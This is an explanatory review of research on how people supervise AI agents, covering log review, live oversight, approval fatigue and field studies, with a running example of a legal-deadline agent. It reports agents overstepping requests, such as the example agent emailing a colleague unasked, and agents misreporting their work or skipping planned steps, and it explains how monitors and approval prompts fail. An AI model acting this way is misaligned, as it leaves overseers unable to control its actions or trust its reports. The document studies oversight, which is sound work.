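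The second study shows that reviewers can easily mistake a difference in approach for an error. Some participants saw only the actions the AI had considered and a score for each. All four faults they reported were disagreements with its strategy, such as asking why it hadn't spent all its money. Others also saw what the AI predicted would happen after each action. They sometimes disagreed with its strategy too, but they also caught predictions that turned out to be false. For the partner, the facts the agent relied on play the same role as those predictions. She can check whether a date came from the invoice, whereas thinking she would have phoned the client is a disagreement about method.

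Neither study had a group that worked without the method, but *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) did. Its 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. Like a partner, they knew the subject but not the technology.

Everyone watched the same game and examined the AI's predictions at two points, where the researchers knew of ten faults. One fault was a prediction that the opponent would have two of a certain kind of soldier in the next round, although the opponent had one building that could produce only one per round. The faults had arisen naturally in the AI, but people in trial runs rarely noticed them, so the researchers exaggerated some.

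| | With After-Action Review (33 people) | Without it (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that identified a real fault | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant, though the last only barely. Khanna and colleagues also write that people using the method were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the gap when read as a ratio of likelihoods. The average shares in the table differ by a factor of about three.

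This is the strongest result for a structured review by people without technical knowledge, but it doesn't show that predicting first helps, because both groups had to predict the AI's next move. Only the After-Action Review group had to say why the AI had acted as it did and what they would change. They also had to finish one line of the AI's reasoning before starting another, and they could label the faults they found. Any of these differences could have caused the improvement, as could the significantly longer time this group spent on the task.

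The researchers also changed the prediction question from what *should* happen, in the 2021 version, to what people thought the AI *would* do, in 2022. A partner who has seen an agent confuse invoices with delivery notes might correctly predict that it will do so again, without implying that she would do the same.

Even with the method, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults, although they knew the AI would lose the game and that their job was to find problems. More than four-fifths of the problems they reported weren't real faults. A partner with results like these would spend much of her time investigating things that weren't wrong.

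### Choosing the moments that matter

A reviewer who compares each of the agent's steps with what she would have done will find many trivial differences. Research on policy summaries offers a way to choose among them. A policy here is the rule a game-playing AI uses to pick its next action, and a policy summary shows a person a few informative moments of the AI's behaviour.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select moments at which the choice of action makes a large difference:

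importance = value of the best available action − value of the worst

The values are the AI's own estimates of the points it will earn. A driver's decision whether to take the right motorway exit has high importance because missing it causes a long delay, while the choice between two side streets that take equally long has almost none.

Forty people watched AIs play a version of Pac-Man in summaries of five short clips, and chose which of two AIs they would want to play on their behalf. The odds of picking the better AI were 12 times as high when the clips showed important moments as when they came from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as when they were chosen at random. One participant explained a choice by saying, "He went the way I would have." In a second experiment with 48 people, avoiding near-identical clips helped further when the two AIs were close in skill. In both experiments,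 participants' confidence was an unreliable guide to their accuracy.

A language-model agent doesn't normally keep a table of values for its possible actions. Amir and Amir also warn that a poor player, even with such a table, may not recognise the moments that people would think important. The limitation agent showed no sign of hesitation when it used the invoice date, so it might well have scored that choice as routine.

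The partner would be better served by a summary of differences. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, put two game-playing AIs in the same situations and recorded where they chose differently. From each such point the software let each AI carry on in its own way for a few steps, and then measured how far apart they had ended up:

importance of a difference = | value of where one AI ends up − value of where the other ends up |

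If two AIs act differently but soon end up in the same place, as when one overtakes a car on the left and the other on the right, the difference scores close to zero. In an experiment where 74 people compared AIs playing the game Frogger, those who saw the most important differences between the AIs identified the better player significantly more often than those who saw a separate summary of each AI. A second experiment, in which 45 people judged how AIs drove on a motorway, gave mixed results.

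The same idea gives a sensible ranking of the differences between the partner's choices and the agent's. Phoning the client and reading the delivery note both lead to 3 March 2026, so that difference scores zero. Counting from the invoice instead of the delivery moves the deadline by 48 days, so it scores higher. But Amitai and Amir compared two pieces of software, and could run each one to see what it would do in any situation. A partner can't say what she would do at every line of a log, so she would have to state her choices in advance for the few points that matter.

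Later work has mostly studied the same kind of AI. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses written summaries of behaviour and compares them with the 2018 method in a user study. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people rated new summaries of several AIs working together as slightly more complete than the old ones but not significantly different in other respects.

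### A test with a language model's plans

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have had people write down the steps they expected before reviewing a language-model agent's work, although one could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), in which 214 people received five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with a plan and a draft from a language model. In three of the tasks, the plan contained a planted error that carried over into the draft.

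People read the plan and the draft, and judged whether both were ready to use, once before the prompts and once after. One group was asked what the AI had assumed in a chosen step of the plan. A second group was asked which step was the most critical and what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts, and a control group answered neither.

Ghosh and colleagues state in their abstract that the prompt about assumptions was the most effective at reducing overreliance. Overreliance was lowest in the group given that prompt, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the what-if prompt group, not the control group. When they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the work accurately than the control group (odds ratio 0.45), whereas the order was the opposite before adjustment. These results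 don't give good reason to conclude that either prompt helps.

People also saw the prompts only after they had read the draft and formed an opinion of it, so the experiment didn't test whether committing to a view earlier would work better. In separate interviews with 12 people, however, the prompts led some of them to return to parts of the plan and source material they had skipped.

### How a partner could use the method

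Before opening the agent's note, the partner could spend a minute or two writing down the steps she expects and the facts that will decide the answer. She needn't work out the answer, which would leave little point in delegating. For a limitation query it is enough to write "six years from the date on the delivery note" and "search both databases". Software would then match her list with the log and show her the differences, with those that change the outcome most at the top:

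| What the partner wrote | What the agent did | What the difference changes |
|---|---|---|
| Count from the date on the delivery note | Counted from the date on the invoice | The deadline becomes 20 April instead of 3 March 2026 |
| – | Emailed the note to a colleague | The colleague has a note with the wrong date |
| Search both databases | Searched one; the other did not respond | The note may overlook a relevant case |

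The steps that match, such as reading the contract and saving the note, are hidden unless she asks for them. She sees all three defects without reading any of the log.

The comparison depends a good deal on how she words the list. If she had written "find the date of breach", the software could have matched it with the agent's own description of its work, and the first row would have disappeared. Naming the document prevents this. A language model would probably do the matching and might match items too loosely, so she should be able to open the matched items too.

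She can't use the list to catch a mistake she shares with the agent. If she forgets to write "check whether the contract is a deed", and the agent doesn't check either, she won't see a difference. For an important file, she could ask a colleague to write a separate list, or add items from a practice guide.

When they differ and the agent is right, as it would be if "delivery" meant loading, she can correct her list and keep it for the next query. After a few such files, the firm would have a written procedure for limitation queries, based on cases where its lawyers and its agent disagreed.

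## Experiments on supervising an agent while it works

Live supervision gives the partner a chance to stop the limitation agent's email before it is sent, after which she can't take it back. But she has to watch the agent while it runs, so live supervision is only worth her time if it catches problems that a later review would miss or catch too late.

### Preventing a bad action and stopping one

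In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues had 48 people supervise agents in a live web environment. The four strategies they compared differed in how the person delegated the work and how closely they took part once it had started. In the limitation example, for instance, a partner might agree a plan and leave the agent to carry it out, or approve every action separately.

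The study separately measured how often the agent did something problematic and how often the person corrected it once it was visible. The choice of strategy affected the agent's behavior more reliably than the person's corrections. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies did not show an equally strong improvement at intervening when a problem appeared.

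Agreeing on a plan before an agent starts work can reduce the number of harmful actions that get through, even if the supervisor is no more alert. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 40 of every 100 runs and its supervisor stops half of those actions, so 20 get through. If agreeing on a plan first cuts the attempts to 20 and she still stops half, 10 get through.

The comparison may also slightly understate the benefit of plans. Agreeing on a plan probably removes the problems that are easiest to foresee, and the rest may be harder to spot. If so, a supervisor who stops the same share of problems has improved.

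Chen and colleagues' qualitative findings help explain why people failed to intervene. The controls they had mattered, but so did whether they recognised, while the agent was working, that their judgment was needed. Someone who mistakes a risky action for a routine one won't press a pause button. The limitation agent's email is easy to misread in this way because it comes straight after the agent has created, written and saved a note. A partner watching the screen might think the agent was just finishing up.

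A plan would help her with the email. The agent's stated plan ended with drafting a note, so software that enforced the plan could stop the agent at line 12 and ask her whether to continue. The plan would not help with the date unless it mentioned the delivery note.

Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure. Their ratings of the strategies differed most clearly in how much they trusted the agent, and those differences varied with the context.

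### Watching the agent's words and its screen

People supervising an agent live often have to follow both its account of its work and the work itself. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how people cope with this on websites designed to manipulate them. A dark pattern is a design that steers users into a choice they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box. The researchers built 16 websites modelled on shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern.

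Twenty-two people did eight tasks on their own and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. They watched recordings of the agent and could pause them. Letting the recording run counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. Nobody told them beforehand that the study was about manipulation.

The screen showed the agent's plan as text in one panel and its actions in another. Most people switched between the two, and some relied on the text alone. Eight said they often missed actions while switching because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, since the interface showed what it was doing but not why. Interpreting the agent took effort they could have spent examining the website.

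People also tended to look only where the agent looked. One said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, people answered "no" 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. A partner who watched the limitation agent open page 22 might similarly never think about page 19.

Even so, people avoided an average of 85% of the tricks across the 16 websites when supervising, compared with 72% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues describe this as an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results show that people did better when supervising in ten tasks, did worse in two, and avoided 100% of the tricks either way in the other four.

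The agent deserves much of the credit. Running alone, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns, and in the other five tasks it stopped to ask the user for confirmation. Those five are a better test of what the supervisor adds:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
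| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Average | 33% | 54% |

Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the differences between rows mean little. But on average, supervisors let nearly half of these manipulations through, even though the agent had been cautious enough to ask in these tasks.

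They avoided the other tricks without identifying them, partly because they often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. The study counts this as success, which is fair when a website is trying to deceive its users. But a partner who stopped her agent whenever it surprised her would end up doing a lot of its work herself.

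Tang and colleagues tested agents from 2024 and early 2025: Operator, Anthropic's computer-use agent, and four general models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) connected to a browser. These agents' failure rates are weak evidence of how often agents fail in late 2026. Divided attention comes from the people and the screen layout, so there is less reason to expect better models to fix it.

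### A spreadsheet agent that works in steps

An agent that pauses after each meaningful step reduces this pressure, because nothing changes while the person is reading. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces such an agent, a Microsoft Excel add-in called Pista.

In a first test, eight people used a simpler version for a 15-minute task, working out what a food warehouse needed to reorder. They liked seeing the work in steps, but very small steps were tedious and very large ones were hard to check. Five hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict how the change would affect later ones. All eight wanted something like a second reviewer, because they often didn't know what to question.

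Pista therefore pauses only when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It bundles the minor operations in between. At each pause the user sees:

- what the agent did and why
- the formula it used, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills
- suggested questions and corrections

If a lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user checks one formula instead of 500 highlighted cells. When the user corrects a step, Pista rebuilds the later steps from there and keeps the old version for comparison. Before starting, Pista lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values.

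Sixteen people then did one financial task with Pista and one with an ordinary agent, which changed the spreadsheet directly and summarised what it had done. Twelve were graduate students and four worked in financial analytics, which makes this the closest of the experiments to an accountancy practice. Each task had five parts. One involved calculating prices from a separate price list, and the other weighting revenue by probability and removing duplicate entries.

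| Average per session | Pista | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the task completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found, by the person or the tool | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Length of an instruction to the agent | 13 words | 28 words |
| Points made when explaining what the agent had done | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The last two differences were statistically significant. People also sent fewer instructions with Pista than with the ordinary agent. The average for the ordinary agent was 4.00, while the paper gives Pista's as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another. With Pista, people felt more in control and found the agent's steps closer to how they would have done the work themselves. Several said this made it easier to notice when the agent did something they didn't expect.

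People understood the work better and could correct it with less typing, but their spreadsheets were hardly more complete. With only 16 people and such varied results, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. It measured effort by the number of instructions and words, which leaves out the time people spent reading each step and clicking to the next. That time would matter to a busy accountant.

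Sabouri and colleagues go further, arguing that meaningful oversight requires taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better tools for reviewing finished work are not enough. The experiment can't settle this, because Pista both let people act during the work and gave them formulas, explanations and suggested questions that the ordinary agent's summary lacked. A fair test would include a third group that sees the same material only after the agent has finished. Some participants said Pista had led them to problems they would otherwise have missed, but that is their impression of what they would have done without it.

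Trust also rose, and one participant who trusted Pista more felt less need to check thoroughly as a result. Sabouri and colleagues regard trust that grows through checking as well founded. That may be so, but it isn't clear that people who complete about half of a task and trust the agent more are trusting it the right amount.

Pista's rule would make the limitation agent pause at line 04, where the choice of date determines everything that follows. The partner would then see "Took the invoice date and added six years" before the agent started writing the note. The rule might not produce a pause for the email, because the email changes no data and no later step depends on it. Pista also shows a step after carrying it out. That is fine for a spreadsheet, where the user can go back, but a law firm would need the agent to stop before it sends anything.

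### Staying involved without checking

People can take part throughout a task without examining the work. Before their experiment with hidden defects in Python code, described above, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its output without much thought. They said they checked less when the stakes seemed low, they were in a hurry, or the AI had done well so far. One said that even a long exchange can be mindless if the person only types replies like "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this".

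Some did this deliberately, to save effort on work that didn't matter. Others only realised they had done it when something went visibly wrong. One started checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The experiment tested this difference between visible and hidden failure. Each of the 36 programmers got six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, had a hidden defect in two, and in the other two had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining why. The programmers could question the agent, edit its code and run their own examples, but they couldn't hand over a task until the checks passed. They therefore had to act on the visible failures. The hidden defects gave no such signal, and the programmers resolved only 39% of them.

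The hidden defects varied widely in difficulty. Nine of 12 people resolved the one in which the code ignored refunds, but only one of 12 resolved the one in which a program meant to merge overlapping class times also merged classes when one started exactly when the other ended. Lawyers meet a similar boundary problem when they ask whether the day of the breach counts towards the six-year limitation period. Average confidence was 4.5 out of 5 for the refund task and 4.1 for the class times task, so people hardly noticed how much harder the second one was.

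Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their ratings of how sure they were. Sixteen people resolved one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher, out of 5, on the task where they had succeeded. A firm might therefore learn more by asking a reviewer whether she checked as carefully as usual than by asking how sure she is. However, participants gave these ratings after the work, and finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough.

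People's visible activity was a poor guide to whether they resolved a hidden defect. They spent 62% of the time not typing when they resolved one, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished success from failure. A firm that counted its partners' clicks and comments as evidence of supervision could well reward the less effective supervisors.

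Some participants also left the checking to the agent, asking it to write the tests or handle unusual cases. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover. But if the partner asked the limitation agent to "double-check the deadline", it might just add six years to 20 April 2020 again.

A visible failure earlier in the session didn't make people better at finding hidden defects overall. They resolved 39% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure and 40% of those that came after. In the same experiment, results were much better immediately after a failure, but the overall figures don't show that improvement.

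### How approval requests wear out a reviewer

The obvious way to make sure that a supervisor misses nothing is to ask her to approve everything. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how this can backfire. The reviewer starts fresh and catches every harmful action in the requests she sees. After a certain number of requests, her attention starts to fail:

chance of catching a harmful action = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

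Here ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is her capacity, the number she can handle before she tires. If her capacity is 25, she catches everything up to the 25th request. Her chance of catching a problem then falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays there.

Suppose that a firm's agents take 100 actions in a day, of which 10 would be harmful. Software ranks the actions by risk and asks the partner to approve the riskiest. The ranking is good but imperfect, so a longer list of requests includes more of the harmful actions. If these are spread evenly through the requests, the model gives:

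| Approval requests | Harmful actions among them | Average chance of catching each | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 30 | 8 | 99% | 7.9 |
| 50 | 9 | 87% | 7.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |

A set of 100 requests includes every harmful action, but the supervisor catches fewer of them than she would with 30 requests. The extra 70 requests add only two harmful actions, and they tire her out before she reaches many of the others.

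Turan ran a simulation of this kind on 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be hard to classify. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending her everything let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when she saw everything.

Turan makes clear that these results come from a model. He assumed the fatigue curve and didn't measure it in anyone. Real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh, recover after a break, and find some requests more tiring than others. The model shows how harm would occur if people tire in roughly this way, and there is some evidence that people skip reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 80 of the 290 reports it analysed to users who had let the agent act without asking.

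The case for fewer requests also depends on how well the software ranks risk. If it picked 30 of the 100 actions at random, they would include only three harmful ones on average, and the partner would catch about three. She would catch more, between five and six, by reviewing all 100, even if she were tired. A firm therefore needs some evidence that the remaining requests would cover the riskiest actions before it cuts back on approvals.

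People may not agree on which actions are safe. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45. Partners might well disagree too, for example about whether an agent may email a colleague inside the firm.

If the partner had to approve every step the limitation agent takes, she would get 12 requests per file, the last of them for the email. On her first file of the day, she would reach that request well within her capacity. If she supervised six such files in a row, the email in the sixth would be her 72nd request, and she would have a 20% chance of stopping it.

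### Supervising with little time

No experiment here gave one group of busy professionals the same information during the work that another group received afterwards. Pista's comes closest, and it found better understanding with little difference in the finished work. The choice between live supervision and after-the-fact review therefore rests largely on what each can still change:

| Defect in the limitation run | If she checks afterwards | If she supervises live |
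|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | She can correct it, provided nobody has acted on it | She can correct it before the agent writes the note, if she recognises the invoice date |
| Missing search | She can run it then | She can ask for another attempt at once, but gains little |
| Unrequested email | Too late | She can stop it |

Reviewing the agent's work afterward fits a busy day better than supervising it live. The partner can review between meetings, and in the Microsoft and HANSEL experiments people typically needed two to five minutes to check a finished answer. Live supervision has to happen when the agent is ready. If the agent stops at line 04 at 9:02 and the partner is in court until noon, she gets her note in the afternoon, even though the work takes less than three minutes.

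A few spare minutes are probably most useful at the start, when she is already there to give the agent its task. The rate of problematic actions was lower under Chen and colleagues' plan-based strategies, which suggests that supervision helps most at this stage. She could agree the plan, name the delivery note as the source of the date, and say that nothing should leave the file without her approval.

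While the agent runs, it should interrupt her only for actions she couldn't reverse later and for departures from what they agreed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that interfaces organise live updates around the user's goals and show changes to the terms of the delegation, so that people don't have to approve individual actions. In the limitation run, this would mean one interruption, for the email, or two if the software noticed that the agent had used the wrong document.

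Software could also watch for signs of trouble and call someone only when it finds them. *CURA* (2026) describes such an alarm for computer-use agents, based on signs such as how much effort the agent is spending and how the screen is changing. The alarm called in a stronger AI model on 38 runs, and this rescued 23 of 70 failures. With only 38 alarms, at least 32 of the failures raised none. The alarm might miss a case like the limitation agent, which worked quickly and had only one error, which it passed over without a struggle.

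When the agent does interrupt her, a prompt like "Allow mail.send?" invites a quick yes. A more useful request would read: "Send the note to J. Marsh? You did not ask for this. The note says the client can sue until 20 April 2026, counting from the invoice date." This takes a few seconds to read, and a partner who knows limitation law has a fair chance of spotting the problems with both the email and the date.

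## What interviews and field studies show about people who supervise agents

Most people in the experiments knew they were expected to check an agent's work. In an ordinary office, people decide for themselves how much to read. Researchers have studied those decisions by interviewing people who use agents, watching them work and analysing records of real sessions.

### What developers do before, during and after a run

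Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and nearly all used agents several times a week. They described four forms of supervision, which would also make sense for the limitation agent:

| Form | What the developers did | For the limitation agent |
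|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete | Forbid it to send email without asking |
| Planning together | Revised the plan with the agent, split the task into small pieces, sometimes wrote the hardest part themselves | Agree that it will count from the delivery note |
| Live monitoring | Glanced at the log, or noticed that a run was taking oddly long | Notice the search that timed out |
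| Review afterwards | Read the changes, ran tests, asked for corrections | Check the date against the bundle |

The developers put most of their effort into planning and review. They rarely monitored the agent live, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning as it ran. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small, often taking the agent a minute or less. Correcting an agent halfway through worked badly, and one developer found it easier to stop the run, rewrite the request and start again.

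This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based supervision. But the interviews show only that developers think planning is worth the effort, which doesn't establish that it works.

How much the developers read afterward depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would ask him exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was tiring partly because they hadn't written the code, and partly because they had to review all of it again after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else. The partner would have the same problem if she told the limitation agent to correct the date. She would have to reread the whole note in case the old count of 19 days left still appeared in another paragraph.

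To save time, the developers relied on four shortcuts. The experiments and measurements described earlier give some idea of how safe each one is.

| Shortcut | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did | In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, agents skipped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects that passed the automatic checks, and programmers resolved only 39% of them |
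| Skim for anything that looks odd | In the Microsoft studies, a total that included an estimated ticket price looked ordinary |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Python beginners resolved 17% of the planted defects, advanced programmers 57% |

Trusting the agent seems most dangerous on unfamiliar subjects, because people check least where they are least likely to notice a mistake. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". A property lawyer could easily approve an agent's note on tax in the same way.

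Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. As with the partner and her agent, agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right if the two agents tend to make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. That seems right, but interviews can't establish which shortcuts are good enough. The researchers didn't check the developers' work for errors, and people can't describe errors they never noticed. The 17 participants were heavy users, mostly from one company, so the study also can't show how common these habits are. The interviews are more useful for finding things experimenters hadn't thought to test, such as how much supervision happens before the agent starts.

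### Where attention goes during a task

A small observational study supports what the developers said about themselves. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers whose experience ranged from less than a year to more than ten years. Each used Cline, a coding agent, to write a script that finds a particular Excel file and copies some of its data into a new one.

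All four participants concentrated while planning. Three looked through the files before starting and read the agent's plan carefully. When the agent began to work and text filled the screen, two of them looked around the room. At the end, they mostly checked whether the new Excel file looked right. The one who found a problem went back and gave the agent clearer instructions, but the others saw no reason to look further.

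In a survey immediately afterward, none of the four could say how many functions (named blocks of code) the script contained. Only two understood what the first function did, and only two could adequately analyse whether the script would handle unusual cases.

The question about the number of functions is a poor test of supervision. A partner could review a note well and not remember how many documents the agent had opened. Not knowing what the code does is more serious, because an error in it might appear only with a different Excel file. But the study had four people, one task and nobody working without an agent, so it can't show how much of this the agent caused. Engineers may also forget the details of scripts they write themselves.

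### Failures that developers noticed

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied complaints on a much larger scale in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They collected 20,574 sessions of developers using coding agents on real projects, and used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass removed unsupported cases, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

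| What the developer objected to | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| It misunderstood what the developer wanted | 27% |
| It misreported its own work | 23% |
| It wrote faulty code | 18% |
| It misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% |
| It did more than the developer had asked | 10% |

Some episodes fall into more than one row. The misunderstandings resemble the limitation agent's choice of date. In 44% of them, the developer's request left out something important, and the agent filled the gap with something plausible but wrong. The agents that did too much resemble the one that sent an email. Some treated a question about the code as permission to change it.

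In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust. Another 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as the loss of unsaved work. These shares are approximate because the language model was least reliable at judging severity, where it matched the experts in 64% of cases.

The developer noticed the failure in every episode because the researchers counted a failure only if a developer objected to it, so they can't say what share of all failures developers catch. The data would not include a wrong date that nobody questioned or a mistake that the developer fixed by hand without comment.

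Only 9% of the episodes had a resolution visible in the conversation. Others may also have been resolved, since people often don't write that something now works. Among the visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91% of cases, the developer took over in 6%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%.

Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that developers are what keeps these agents safe. But their method partly guarantees that result, because it doesn't count mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed before anyone complained. The figures show that developers do a lot of correcting, but they don't measure how much agents correct on their own.

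Comparing agents that work inside a code editor with agents run from a command line is more useful for a law firm. Developers follow the editor agents closely, and often use the command-line agents to hand over a larger job. They objected less often to the command-line agents (0.05 episodes per message, compared with 0.13 for the editor agents). But when the command-line agents did damage, it reached outside systems in 8% of cases, compared with 2% for the editor agents. The tools and tasks also differed, so the looser supervision may not be the cause.

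Complaints became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026. A growing share of them were about agents breaking instructions or misreporting their work, though neither problem necessarily became more common. More than a quarter of the sessions came from SWE-chat, the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence about false self-reports.

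### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's engineers write in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Of two commentaries on the company's data, Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the approval rate at 93%, and *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) puts it at 97% for requests about single commands.

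A high approval rate can come from a careless reviewer or from a careful one whose agent rarely does anything wrong. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* treats the high rate as a sign of careless approval, and the reviewer in Turan's fatigue model would produce a similar rate. But if an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are harmful, a reviewer who rejects only those 10 approves 99% of the requests, while one who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. To find out which kind of reviewer it has, a firm would need to look at which requests were approved rather than how many.

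Resilient Cyber's commentary puts more weight on how users' behaviour changes with experience than on the approval rate. It reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the figure was more than 40%. Anthropic's report on the data, reproduced at least in part in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), cautions that some of the rise may come from users changing a default setting to suit their preferences.

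Experienced users also interrupt the agent more. A jc-aiwiki summary of the report gives an interruption rate of 5% for people with about 10 sessions and about 9% for experienced users. Experienced users may have learned when to step in, but some increase is likely even if they are no more alert, because someone who has turned off approval requests can stop the agent only by interrupting it. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the average new user from the start.

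Interruptions are rare even at 9%, which fits what the developers said about live monitoring. People seem to object far more often after the agent replies. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-chat in which users interrupted 5% of interactions but pushed back in 41% of turns. Pushing back after the reply would be too late to stop the limitation agent's email, which the agent sent five seconds after saving the note.

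### What OpenClaw users misunderstood

Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, interviewed 16 people who had used, or only considered using, OpenClaw (an agent that works on a person's own computer) or similar systems. The participants included non-technical users, technical users and "expert deployers", who had installed or inspected agents in real settings. Peng and Li report most of their findings for all 16 together, so readers can only partly tell how the groups differed.

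OpenClaw users can add "skills", packages that let the agent do new things. Twelve of the 16 participants knew that skills might be risky but had no concrete idea what one could do. Some weren't sure whether a skill was written instructions or a program that would run on their computer. Many people thought of the agent as an advanced chatbot, and some assumed it would keep asking before it acted.

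Non-technical users often saw installation as a job for a friend or a paid installer, and relied on that person's judgment to keep them safe. Some technical users knew they could run the agent in an isolated part of the computer, but couldn't explain what this would protect. Even technically experienced people inspected skills only selectively. Peng and Li don't describe any misunderstanding specific to the expert deployers.

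People readily thought of the agent reading documents or using stored credentials. They were less likely to think of lasting changes, such as altered settings, scheduled tasks or programs it had left running. This was true across technical backgrounds, though people varied in how precisely they could name the changes that worried them.

Many users didn't know whether uninstalling the agent would also remove what it had added. Non-technical users worried about this most, but technical users worried too, because they knew how many places an agent could change. Their uncertainty was largely justified. A law firm that stopped using an agent would face the same question about client documents, passwords and scheduled jobs.

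The participants wanted a record of what the agent had done, not just more warnings before it acted. Peng and Li had shown them sketches of such records during the interviews, which may have encouraged that answer. Wanting a record also doesn't mean it would help them. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people generally did best with the designs they liked least.

### AgentTrace

Peng and Li then designed AgentTrace, an interface for inspecting an agent's work after it finishes. It has five views, shown here with what each might contain for the limitation agent:

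| View | For the limitation run |
|---|---|
| Timeline of the task | Read the file, worked out the date, searched, wrote and saved the note, sent it |
| Resources the agent touched | Documents D-118 and D-131, two databases, J. Marsh's email address |
| Permission history | Sent from the firm's email tool; nobody approved it |
| What led to each action | No request from the partner led to the email |
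| Lasting changes | A new note on the client's file and a copy in a colleague's inbox |

The researchers tested a mock-up on 12 other people, some of them less technical. Each person looked at three finished runs, both in AgentTrace and as a chat-style summary with a simplified text log. In one run, the agent completed its task but left a program running in the background.

| Average result | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
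|---|---|---|
| Factual questions about the run answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions identified (out of 5) | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Plan for inspecting or undoing changes (out of 4) | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Confidence in judging safety (1–7) | 3.1 | 5.4 |

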